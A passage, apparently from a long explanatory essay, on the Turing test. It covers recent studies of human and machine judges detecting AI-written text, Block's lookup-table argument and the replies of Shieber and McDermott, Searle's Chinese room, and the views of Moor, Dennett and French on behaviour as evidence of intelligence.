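| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the machine's | 2.09 | 85% |
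| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Find the human's | 2.01 | 84% |

The percentages are approximate, and those for GPT-5 are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from a handful of judgements, with a correction that keeps a perfect score finite. With so few judgements, even a judge who made no mistakes would score only about 2.56. GPT-5 was probably right closer to 90% of the time.

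People were still better than chance at telling GPT-5's answers from a human's, but only slightly so when they were asked to find the human's answer. With one human answer and one machine answer to choose from, finding the human's is logically the same task as finding the machine's. Yet the wording of the instruction changed people's accuracy by about ten points.

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and conversational tone. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each feature and adds up the results, to predict which answer was the human's. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 writes more like a person than GPT-4 did, but ordinary features such as punctuation and typing errors still distinguished it from the human in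 most pairs, so people's difficulty with GPT-5 was mostly a failure of readout.

This is partly because the human judges relied on outdated clues. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers no longer differed in length, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's. Judges still gave length substantial weight and made little use of these differences. People who often used chatbots had adjusted better, at least when asked to find the machine's answer.

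GPT-4's score of −1.11 shows a clear failure of readout. When asked to find the human's answer, it usually chose the longer one, which was usually its own. If it had reversed every verdict, it would have been right about 70% of the time.

Judges do not reliably report which clues they used. GPT-5 wrote that a detailed, readable answer pointed to a machine, but when choosing, it treated detail and readability as signs of a human. Its choices were much better than people's, but its accounts of the clues behind them were less faithful.

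This method can show that information is present, but not that it is absent. If the regression had scored 50%, someone using a different list of features might still have found a difference. So Hayes and Ford's objection also applies to measurements of encoding.

The materials were also narrow, since judges read fixed written answers to eight short stories and could not ask follow-up questions. Nobody told the models to imitate a person, which presumably made them easier to detect than a model with a persona prompt. The regression had learned from labelled examples, while each person made one judgement without practice.

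### Going back over the live games

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, June 2026) fills the largest of these gaps by using real Turing test conversations. The study tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The judges had to identify which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games. GPT-5.5 was right in 75.9%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, in 89.4%.

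When witnesses had no persona prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude were each right more than 93% of the time. Against witnesses with a persona, their accuracy fell to 58% and 59%, and the interrogators' was about 40%. GPTZero did about equally well either way. So when GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed, the text that the interrogators were reading contained evidence that they were machines.

GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in text, detected ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 detected it every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. They also caution that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' writing. A detector might do worse against a new model.

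Machines do not always judge better than people, either. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones showed GPT-4o the transcripts of 616 games in which an interrogator questioned a single witness. GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time, largely because it called 81% of the witnesses human. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, reports an average accuracy of 45% for nine AI models and 73% for people.

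Rathi and colleagues also had 50 students read the transcripts and judge the witnesses. The students were right 60% of the time and the interrogators who had asked the questions 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is surprising, since the freedom to follow up a suspicious answer is supposed to be the great strength of Turing's game. One explanation they offer is that interrogators did not know which questions would be most revealing, which would support Hayes and Ford. The other is that the models were good enough to withstand questioning. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, since asking questions would add little under either.

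### Letting any agent ask the questions

If the result depends so much on the interrogator, the definition of a pass ought to say who the interrogator was. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, proposed such a definition in May 2026. An agent, in their sense, is anything that exchanges messages in turn, so a person and a language model both qualify. To test agent A against agent B, one copy of B acts as interrogator. Half the time the hidden witness is another copy of B, and half the time it is A imitating B. A passes if

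probability that B is right ≤ ½ + ε

where ε (epsilon) is a margin that the experimenters choose. Turing's test becomes, roughly, the case in which B is a human being. In a more general version, the interrogator can be a third agent that is neither A nor B.

Mitropolsky and colleagues tested nine language models in 2,160 games, scoring each on how often it fooled the others and how well it saw through them. The resulting ranking broadly matched those from standard ability tests, although the game has no fixed questions. They say this does not establish that the game measures general intelligence. The samples were small, with 25 to 40 games for most pairings, and interrogators relied on both hard questions and stylistic quirks.

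Their data include a pass that means almost nothing. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, imitated OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 rejected it in 36 of 38 games. But GPT-5.4 also rejected genuine copies of itself in 32 of 39 games. Overall it was right about 56% of the time, so Gemini passes if the margin is ten points above chance, but only because GPT-5.4 thought nearly every player was an impostor.

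GPT-5.4's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 is more impressive, because Claude, as interrogator, had shown that it could tell copies of itself from another model. It recognised real copies of itself in 39 of 40 games and rejected the small model Ministral 8B every time, yet it accepted GPT-5.4 as a copy in all 40 games. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had similarly shown that they could tell humans from ELIZA.

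Even so, Claude's skill depended on what it was allowed to look for. With the ordinary instructions, it caught Qwen3 32B imitating it in 24 of 25 games. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told it to ignore style and questions of identity and test ability instead, it caught Qwen3 in only 7 of 25. Telling it to ask difficult questions as well raised this to 15.

More turns also helped, but only when the interrogator was good. Claude's success rate against Gemini's imitation rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Gemini continued to fool Ministral regardless of the number of turns.

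Mitropolsky and colleagues also define a much stricter kind of imitation, in which A's replies match B's so closely, after any possible run of messages, that practically no interrogator could tell them apart. That comes close to what Zhao and colleagues mean by a failure of encoding, and it would answer Hayes and Ford completely. But there are infinitely many possible runs of messages, and Mitropolsky and colleagues say there is no good way to test for this kind of imitation.

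## Could a machine give all the right answers and not be intelligent?

Block argued in 1981 that a machine that replied sensibly after every possible run of messages might still have no intelligence at all. Mitropolsky and colleagues say researchers have no good way to check all those replies. If researchers could check them and found every one sensible, no cleverer interrogator could expose the machine, and Hayes and Ford's worry about the questions nobody thought to ask would disappear, but Block's objection would remain.

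He defends a view he calls psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could match in everything they do, and everything they would have done if people had spoken to them differently, yet one might be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being brighter than somebody else.

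### Removing the judge

Block begins by improving the definition he wants to refute. His first objection is that it relies on a human judge, who may be too strict and fail an intelligent machine because its "machinish" style gives it away. Asking the judge instead whether the witness is as intelligent as an average person would make the definition circular, and the judge might still hold the style against the machine.

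A judge may also be too lenient. ELIZA, the weak machine in Jones and Bergen's experiment, looks for key words such as "father" and gives a stock reply. Yet its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block argues that whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible interrogators tend to be.

He therefore supposes that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning a judge or intelligence. This is a large concession to his opponents, because he doubts that anyone can. He also replaces the disposition to answer sensibly with the capacity to do so, because people who are paralysed, or who have decided to play the fool, have no tendency to give sensible answers but keep the ability. Intelligence becomes "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", so the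 system must be able to handle every remark that someone might have made, as well as the remarks they did make.

This definition avoids an objection that defeated similar accounts of pain. A stoic can hide pain perfectly and an actor can fake it perfectly, so pain can't simply be a tendency to wince and groan. But it is hard to imagine anyone faking intelligence perfectly, over every possible conversation, without being intelligent. Block set out to describe a machine that could do this.

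### The lookup machine

As Shieber points out, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy observed in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our ordinary idea of it. Block later worked out such a machine in detail.

Block imagines a test that lasts an hour. A typist can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in that time. A large, clever and well-funded team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if he asked her to answer silly questions at a teletype.

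The machine stores these strings. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a string that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. A more compact version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each remark the interrogator might make and a new branch from that reply for each remark that might come next.

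If the team has done its job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it meets the definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to whoever on the team thought of it. Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its replies.

Block's argument does not imply that only things built like us can think. Suppose we met Martians, traded with them and enjoyed their films, and then discovered that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. He rules out at least one kind of processing but does not require any particular kind. He also does not think that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. A machine with general mechanisms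 for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child does after years of its parents' efforts.

### Borrowed chess

A critic might say that Block is giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block answers with a story he had heard was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. Anyone watching only one board would think Jones a genius. Once we learn his method, which he found in a comic book, we no longer think so, but we haven't changed what we mean by "intelligent".

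The story shows that good performance can mislead, but it differs from the case of the lookup machine. Jones needs live grandmasters, whereas the programmers finish their work before the conversation starts and never learn what the interrogator asked. Block adds in a note that echoing other people's intelligence is not what makes the machine unintelligent. An identical machine that came into being by cosmic accident would be just as stupid, because it would still only search a list. His verdict therefore rests on how simple the search is, and the chess story doesn't show whether that simplicity is a good enough reason to call the machine unintelligent.

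### How large the table would be

Block estimates the size himself. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical English sentences of 20 words at about 10<sup>30</sup>. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 such sentences. The number of possible strings is then

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

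which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The figure is too high for the machine he describes, because it includes strings in which the machine's own remarks are beside the point. In the tree version only the interrogator's sentences multiply the branches. If the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, the finished tree has 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

The tree becomes too large to store long before the hour is up. After the interrogator's eighth sentence it has (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>8</sup> = 10<sup>120</sup> branches. The physicist Lloyd (2001) calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can hold about 10<sup>90</sup> bits in its matter and energy. If gravitation can store information too, the total rises to about 10<sup>120</sup>, though he offers this figure provisionally because physicists have no complete quantum theory of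 gravity. Shieber made a deliberately generous estimate of 10<sup>200</sup> bits by allowing one bit in every volume at the smallest scale that physics recognises and rounding up.

The next table shows at which of the interrogator's sentences the number of branches reaches or exceeds the number of available bits, using Block's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> possible sentences and then Miller's 10<sup>30</sup>.

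| Store | Bits | 10<sup>15</sup> sentences | 10<sup>30</sup> sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers in 2001 (Lloyd's high estimate) | 10<sup>21</sup> | second | first |
| Matter and energy in the universe (Lloyd) | 10<sup>90</sup> | sixth | third |
| The same with gravitation (Lloyd) | 10<sup>120</sup> | eighth | fourth |
| The universe, generously (Shieber) | 10<sup>200</sup> | fourteenth | seventh |

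Even this flatters the machine. It allows one bit for each branch, but recording which of 10<sup>15</sup> sentences to say next takes about 50.

The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, drawn mostly from a list of 10,000 common words. That allows more than 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages, so the universe could not hold even the replies to the opening message. He estimates that the lookup tree for 50 exchanges would have about 10<sup>17,500</sup> nodes, though multiplying his own figures gives more than 10<sup>18,000</sup>.

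McDermott objects to Block's suggestion that programmers might find ways to shrink the machine without making it any smarter. Suppose the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep," and asks for the name later. A pure lookup machine needs a separate tree for every name. A programmer can merge these trees by having the machine save the name and insert it when needed. This makes the machine enormously smaller, but it now does something other than look up a stored conversation. A programmer who adds enough of these devices to make the machine small enough to build is doing research in artificial intelligence, and the result is no longer obviously stupid.

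### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he is attacking is a claim about a concept. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. More fancifully, he suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording.

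Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but rejects his point about divisible matter. According to work in quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. Shieber's main reply is about what we can learn if a machine actually passes the test. It rests on the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which someone becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions instead of reading a written proof.

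Suppose Peter says that two huge networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks him which it was. If the networks differ, he can work out the answer every time. If they have the same structure, her drawing matches both and he has to guess. A guesser would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. By repeating the test, Victoria can make her remaining doubt as small as she likes, though she never gets a complete proof.

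Shieber treats conversation similarly. Say that a machine lacks the general capacity if it can reply sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. An interrogator draws *k* sequences at random, and the machine handles at least three quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity would do so well is less than

e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>

where e is about 2.718. For 100 sequences that is about one in 500, and for 1,000 it is about one in 10<sup>27</sup>.

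A machine that gives all the right answers from memory must have stored replies to a large share of the possible word sequences, including those nobody tried. Shieber takes English to carry about five bits of information per word, so there are about 2<sup>5*n*</sup> possible sequences of *n* words. A store of 10<sup>200</sup> bits, his estimate of the capacity of the universe, runs out when 5*n* reaches log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>200</sup>), or about 664, which is about 133 words or 40 seconds of speech. If he had underestimated that capacity by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, the limit would still be only about 800 words, or four minutes.

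A store as large as the universe would also be too slow, because a reply from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) requires the whole table to be close enough for signals to cross it during the conversation. This cuts the longest test a memorising machine could pass from about 37 seconds to 27, and removes the need to know the size of the universe. With the storage limit based on surface area, the figure falls to 18 seconds. A machine that filled a sphere a mile in radius, with a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could not pass even a six-second test.

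These limits are for speech, and typing is slower. Someone typing 40 words a minute needs more than three minutes to type 133 words, and the median game in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment had eight messages. Such a game may be too short to rule out a table that fills the universe, though it easily rules out one that fills a building.

The requirement that the interrogator choose at random is harder to meet. Shieber warns that a questioner learns nothing about a machine's general ability by asking only about topics its makers have prepared for. Real interrogators do not collude with the makers, but most of them made small talk, and the things people say about their day are a tiny fraction of all possible remarks. A machine could memorise much of this small talk without coming near the physical limits on storage.

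### Repairing the definition

If the problem is the size of the lookup table, one could amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which each further sentence multiplies the resources needed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged this on Block, and it fits the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's view that the task of intelligence is to avert such explosions. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply to the lookup argument also centres on how the resources needed grow with the length of the conversation.

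Block answers that anyone who adopts the amendment has conceded psychologism, the view he is defending, because the definition now depends partly on how the system produces its replies. He also finds the new condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to hold a conversation, some version of the lookup machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not, because our own mechanisms may only postpone it.

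Block also thinks that someone could get round the amendment. He describes a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a philosopher's body. It calculates how the particles move as light from the screen reaches the philosopher's eyes, and so predicts what the philosopher will type. Because it solves the same equations repeatedly, its task need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. The computer behaves just as the philosopher would, but Block says it is computing the paths of particles to mimic someone doing philosophy, not doing philosophy itself.

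This example is much less persuasive than the lookup machine, and he says only that the computer is "arguably" unintelligent. A list of replies leaves out everything that happens in a philosopher's head between a question and an answer. The particle computer has to calculate all of it, so anyone who thinks intelligence consists in the right organisation of processes can say that the computer has reproduced it. Block makes a similar claim about a machine that simulates a person's psychology, but Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this claim went too far.

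Shieber adopts a version of the amendment and denies that it is arbitrary. We object to the lookup machine because it has memorised everything, and a ban on exponential storage rules out exactly that. He accepts that the ban concerns what happens inside the machine, but argues, against Block, that a long enough conversation can by itself reveal whether the machine satisfies it. He claims to have shown only that the lookup machine argument fails once we stop demanding certainty, not that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

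### Might the table be intelligent after all?

Most of Block's critics agree that the lookup machine would be stupid, but McDermott doesn't think we can be sure even of that. He begins by asking where the table came from. If an actor secretly answered the interrogator live while pretending to be Aunt Bertha, that would plainly be cheating. It would still be cheating if a crowd of actors stayed one message ahead, recording a reply to everything the interrogator might say next, or if a larger crowd stayed two or three messages ahead. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough to matter, so he disqualifies a table that actors wrote in advance as another way of talking to the actors, although nearly everyone has imagined the table being made that way.

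McDermott proposes another origin for the lookup table. He assumes that a program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it has conscious experience. If no such program is possible, he says, there is little point in discussing whether computers could pass the test. The program runs in a loop in which it reads a message, revises its beliefs, replies, and starts again. Compilers, the programs that translate and speed up other programs, often "unroll" a loop by writing out several of its rounds one after another. The test lasts only an hour, so the number of rounds is limited, and so is the number of messages that could arrive in each. Unrolling can therefore continue until the program is just a gigantic tree of instructions of the form "if the message was this, say that", which is the lookup table. No step changed what the program does, so McDermott asks at what point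 it stopped being intelligent.

The lack of a sharp boundary proves little, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. A more specific reply is that the finished table contains Aunt Bertha's answers, not a method for composing them, so at some stage the transformation must work out what the model would say to each message. That looks much like running the model. By McDermott's own reasoning about the actors, the thinking took place when the table was made. McDermott calls the transformations mindless, but that may be true of the compiler without being true of the model it works through. Still, his argument makes it harder to treat the table's stupidity as obvious, because people who judge it stupid usually picture a clerk with a filing cabinet and forget what must have gone into the files.

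The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

The typed machine's behaviour has gaps, such as being unable to discuss this morning's news unless the team keeps updating it. Block replies that someone can be intelligent and know nothing of current events, so the team could write the replies of a Robinson Crusoe who has been away for 25 years. He also extends the example to behaviour in general. He imagines a being whose eyes work like film cameras and send its brain a series of black and white dot pictures. Only a finite number of such series is possible in a given time, so a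 team could in principle list a suitable movement for each one and put the list inside a robot. The robot would then act as a person would in every situation, and a critic who objects to the machine's behaviour would have to find something that the robot does wrong.

McDermott doubts that anyone has described this lookup-table robot in enough detail to imagine it. Its table would have to cover every physically possible course of events around the robot, perhaps down to the atoms within a light-hour.

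### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a similar-looking argument in 1980. He imagines himself in a room, knowing no Chinese, with a rulebook in English. People pass Chinese characters in through a slot, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His replies are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Block objects to one very crude kind of processing, while Searle's conclusion applies to every program, however sophisticated. Searle's conclusion is also more about whether words mean anything to the system than about whether the system can reason. Block rejects the general conclusion and holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

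The best-known answer is the systems reply. On this view, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including its rules, notes and stored information, understands Chinese, just as a person can understand English although no single nerve cell does. Searle responds that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his memory would then contain a second system, whose understanding he does not share. McDermott says it is a common mistake to pick one part of a computer, imagine a person doing its job, and credit the computer with that person's state of mind. This objection exposes a gap in Searle's argument but does not show that the whole system understands Chinese, and it will not persuade someone who finds that idea absurd.

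### Trained language models

The lookup machine, which philosophers now often call Blockhead, still appears in discussions of language models, including the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Shieber's arithmetic shows that the models that pass Turing tests are not machines of this kind. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has about 405 billion numerical weights, which take up about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits at 16 bits each. At five bits of information per word, that is enough to store a yes or a no for every possible eight-word message but not for every nine-word message, so the model could not store a reply for every possible conversation.

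So a sceptic can't say that a model is known to be unintelligent because it is a lookup table, but a weaker claim may still be true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, so memory alone does not explain correct answers to new questions. But it also notes that large models can store individual training examples. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the sceptical position that a model memorises great quantities of text and extends it to new cases with shallow rules of thumb. They cite a network that first memorised sums in modular arithmetic, the kind used for telling the time on a clock face, then learned a general method and discarded what it had memorised.

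Block thought that a "hybrid" of a modest number of stored conversations and tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people in the test, since people get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject. McDermott insisted in 2013 that scripted chatbots came nowhere near passing and that making them ten times longer would not help. Jones and Bergen's interrogators later usually spotted ELIZA, which supports his view of scripts. But the programs that passed did not rely on the explicit theories of grammar, meaning and conversation that he expected a successful program to need.

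Block's argument also does not imply that a model's intelligence must belong to the people whose text it learned from. By his standard, a joke that a model repeats word for word from its training text is like Jones's pun in the stored conversations. But if the model uses something general it has learned to make a new joke about the interrogator's last remark, the credit for that joke belongs to the model.

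Block does not say how to classify machines that fall between a list of stored conversations and a clearly intelligent system. He says that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more about what this richness is. His argument doesn't need a fuller account, because a list of stored conversations falls short on any plausible one. But a trained model may use general methods for some questions and stock answers for others, and a sensible reply does not show which produced it.

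## Why might behaviour still be the best evidence of intelligence?

People decide that a colleague can think without examining her brain, even though her sensible replies do not show how she produced them. Defenders of the Turing test ask why machines should have to meet a stricter standard.

### The polite convention

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied in the 1950 paper that, at its most extreme, this view means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, one could be sure that another man thinks only by being him. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Turing wrote that instead of arguing about it continually, "it is usual to have the polite convention that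 everyone thinks".

Turing also imagined an interrogator asking Jefferson's sonnet writer why it chose "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The witness says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness replies that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that kept this up as an easy contrivance.

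This does not prove that such a machine thinks, but anyone who accepts behaviour as evidence of thought in people and rejects it in machines needs a reason. Sceptics do have one. Each of us knows from our own case that we think, and other people resemble us in body, ancestry and upbringing as well as in behaviour. A machine may resemble us only in behaviour. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) defends a version of the test but grants that our confidence in other minds falls as we move from people to other mammals, invertebrates and man-made things.

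Sceptics have a further reason to doubt behavioural evidence from language models. These models learn from a vast amount of writing by people about their own thoughts and feelings, so we should expect them to produce similar sentences whether or not they have thoughts and feelings themselves. A defender can answer that children also learn from other people how to talk about their feelings. So learning the words from us does not show that a model lacks thoughts and feelings, but it does make its words weaker evidence of them.

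### Evidence that can be overturned

James Moor, in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976), treated passing the Turing test as inductive evidence, which supports a conclusion without proving it. *Turing Test*, a survey of the debate's first fifty years by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, gives his two reasons for thinking this evidence is good. First, an interrogator can test, directly or indirectly, almost any activity we would count as a sign of thinking. Second, the format encourages severe testing, because skill at a single task is not enough to pass.

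The strength of such evidence depends on how often a machine that does not think would pass anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a thinking machine passes ÷ chance that an unthinking machine passes)

Suppose you put the odds that a machine thinks at 1 to 20, and expect a thinking machine to pass an indistinguishability test half the time. If an unthinking machine would pass once in 100 attempts, a pass multiplies the odds by 50, making them 5 to 2, so the machine probably thinks. If an unthinking machine would pass one time in four, a pass only doubles the odds, to 1 to 10.

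Sceptics and defenders mostly disagree about how likely an unthinking machine is to pass. Moor was right that the format allows severe testing, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, which makes it easier for such a machine to pass.

Moor held that we can judge a machine intelligent from its behaviour without knowing its inner workings, though a discovery about them might overturn that judgement. He can therefore agree with Block that the lookup machine is stupid, since finding its list of stored conversations is the kind of discovery that should change our minds.

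Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that the best explanation of a computer's success might be a mechanical one that mentions only its structure, program and surroundings. Moor answered that explanations at different levels can be compatible. An engineer can explain a chess computer's move by its circuits, and a player can explain it by the threat to the queen. But some mechanical explanations leave nothing for talk of thinking to add. For example, ELIZA's rules fully explain why it asked a user about their father.

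Moor conceded that the test is of little use in guiding research. Proudfoot argues in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that Moor's reading also gives up Turing's concern with the nature of intelligence. On Moor's account, we learn from the test only that intelligence is some property that success in the game indicates.

### A few questions for a great many abilities

Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that playing the imitation game is only one example of what thinking things do. As Saygin and colleagues recount, he compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but can show only that it picks up dust. John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine that played this particular game well could do a great many things.

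The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004) uses an analogy to explain why a few questions might be enough to test for intelligence. His quick test for a great city is whether, on a randomly chosen day, a person can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua*, a dish of pike dumplings, for lunch. These things do not make a city great, but a city that has them all almost certainly has thousands of other things that the test doesn't check.

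Dennett thought conversation could be a quick probe of the same kind. In one of his examples, the witness has to explain a joke. A genie grants an Irishman two wishes, and he asks for a pint of Guinness. He finds that the glass refills itself as he drinks, so he uses his second wish to get another one. Someone who can explain this must know about wishes, drinking and people's habits, and must see that the man hasn't noticed he doesn't need a second glass.

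A good question can also quickly reveal a system's limits. Dennett tested CYRUS, a program by Janet Kolodner that answered questions as if it were the American secretary of state Cyrus Vance. It handled many questions well, but when he asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no.

The probe works only if nobody has prepared for it. Dennett wrote that if Great Falls, Montana, wanted to get onto his list of great cities, it could hire some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. It would pass without becoming a great city. The probe relies on cities with these things usually having the other things that make a city great, and that stops being true once a town buys them in order to pass.

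It is hard to say whether language models meet this condition. Their makers did not build them just to win Turing's game, and they can do far more than chat. But Jones and Bergen tried several persona prompts and chose theirs because it won. Models also learn by predicting what people write, which is close to what an interrogator checks. A defender can reply that imitating human writing is a much broader task than imitating a Rembrandt, and that a system may need a good deal of knowledge to predict the explanation of a joke that is new to it. An interrogator can protect the probe by asking things nobody could have prepared for, which is also why Shieber wants questions drawn at random.

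### Questions that call for a human body

Robert French accepts that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he objects that a strict test would be too hard for anything except a person. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he describes "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime.

An example from French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, asks what a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like:

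- a cup of cold water poured on your head
- a slap on the backside
- a foot waking up after being asleep
- a mouthful of cold soup

Everyone French asked chose the foot. They had never thought about the question before, but could answer at once by comparing sensations they remembered, and a machine with no mouth or feet has no such memories.

A machine could guess the answer to one question, so the interrogator prepares many. Before the test, she puts them to a large sample of people from the same population as the human witness and records the spread of their answers, which French calls the human subcognitive profile. She then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the profile. If each answer gives her only a 60% chance of favouring the real human, and the questions are independent, a majority of 100 questions will favour the human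 about 97% of the time.

French argues that if we banned these questions as unfair, nobody could say where the ban should stop. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just read "bread", and an interrogator could check whether a witness does too. If critics object that this has nothing to do with intelligence, she can ask how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a film star or a teddy bear. If they object to invented words, she can ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places, and the answer still depends on knowing what children do in autumn.

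A strict test can therefore detect differences between the witnesses' bodies, which Turing meant the typed answers to hide. French points out that an interrogator could ask both witnesses to put their noses to a mark on the screen, then flash letters where a human eye has its blind spot. The human would miss the letters. To pass, a machine would have to know where the blind spot falls and pretend not to see them.

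The test also measures whether something has lived a human life. French imagines an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a machine certainly flies if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail. People also fail French's test if they come from another culture or have an unusual body. He accepts this because he thinks failing shows nothing. But then only machines that are almost exactly like us can pass.

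### French's prediction and language models

French predicted in 1990 that no machine would pass the Turing test unless it had experienced the world as people do. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a machine could get the associations people form through experience from text. He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name, he counted how many of the pages containing "teddy" and "bear" had a word beginning with "Flu" close to "bear". He did the same for "Flugly" as the name of a film star and of an accountant in a comic film, then converted the results to a scale from 1 to 10.

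| Flugly as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All matching pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

This is the order French had given, though he thought the name would suit the accountant well. The evidence is thin because the actress's score depends on a single page and the scale always gives the lowest item 1 and the highest 10. French replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the method fails even on simple questions, because it ignores context and the relations between words. He added that a clever interrogator would identify the computer even if it could answer many of them.

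By 2012, French had partly changed his view. French (2012) granted that huge collections of data, including a recording of most of a child's waking life up to the age of three, might let computers answer questions about people's feelings that had once been hopeless for them. He was still convinced that no machine would pass the test in the foreseeable future, because there would always be another odd fact about the human body to ask about. One of his examples was that people who press their palms together and fold down their middle fingers cannot separate their ring fingers.

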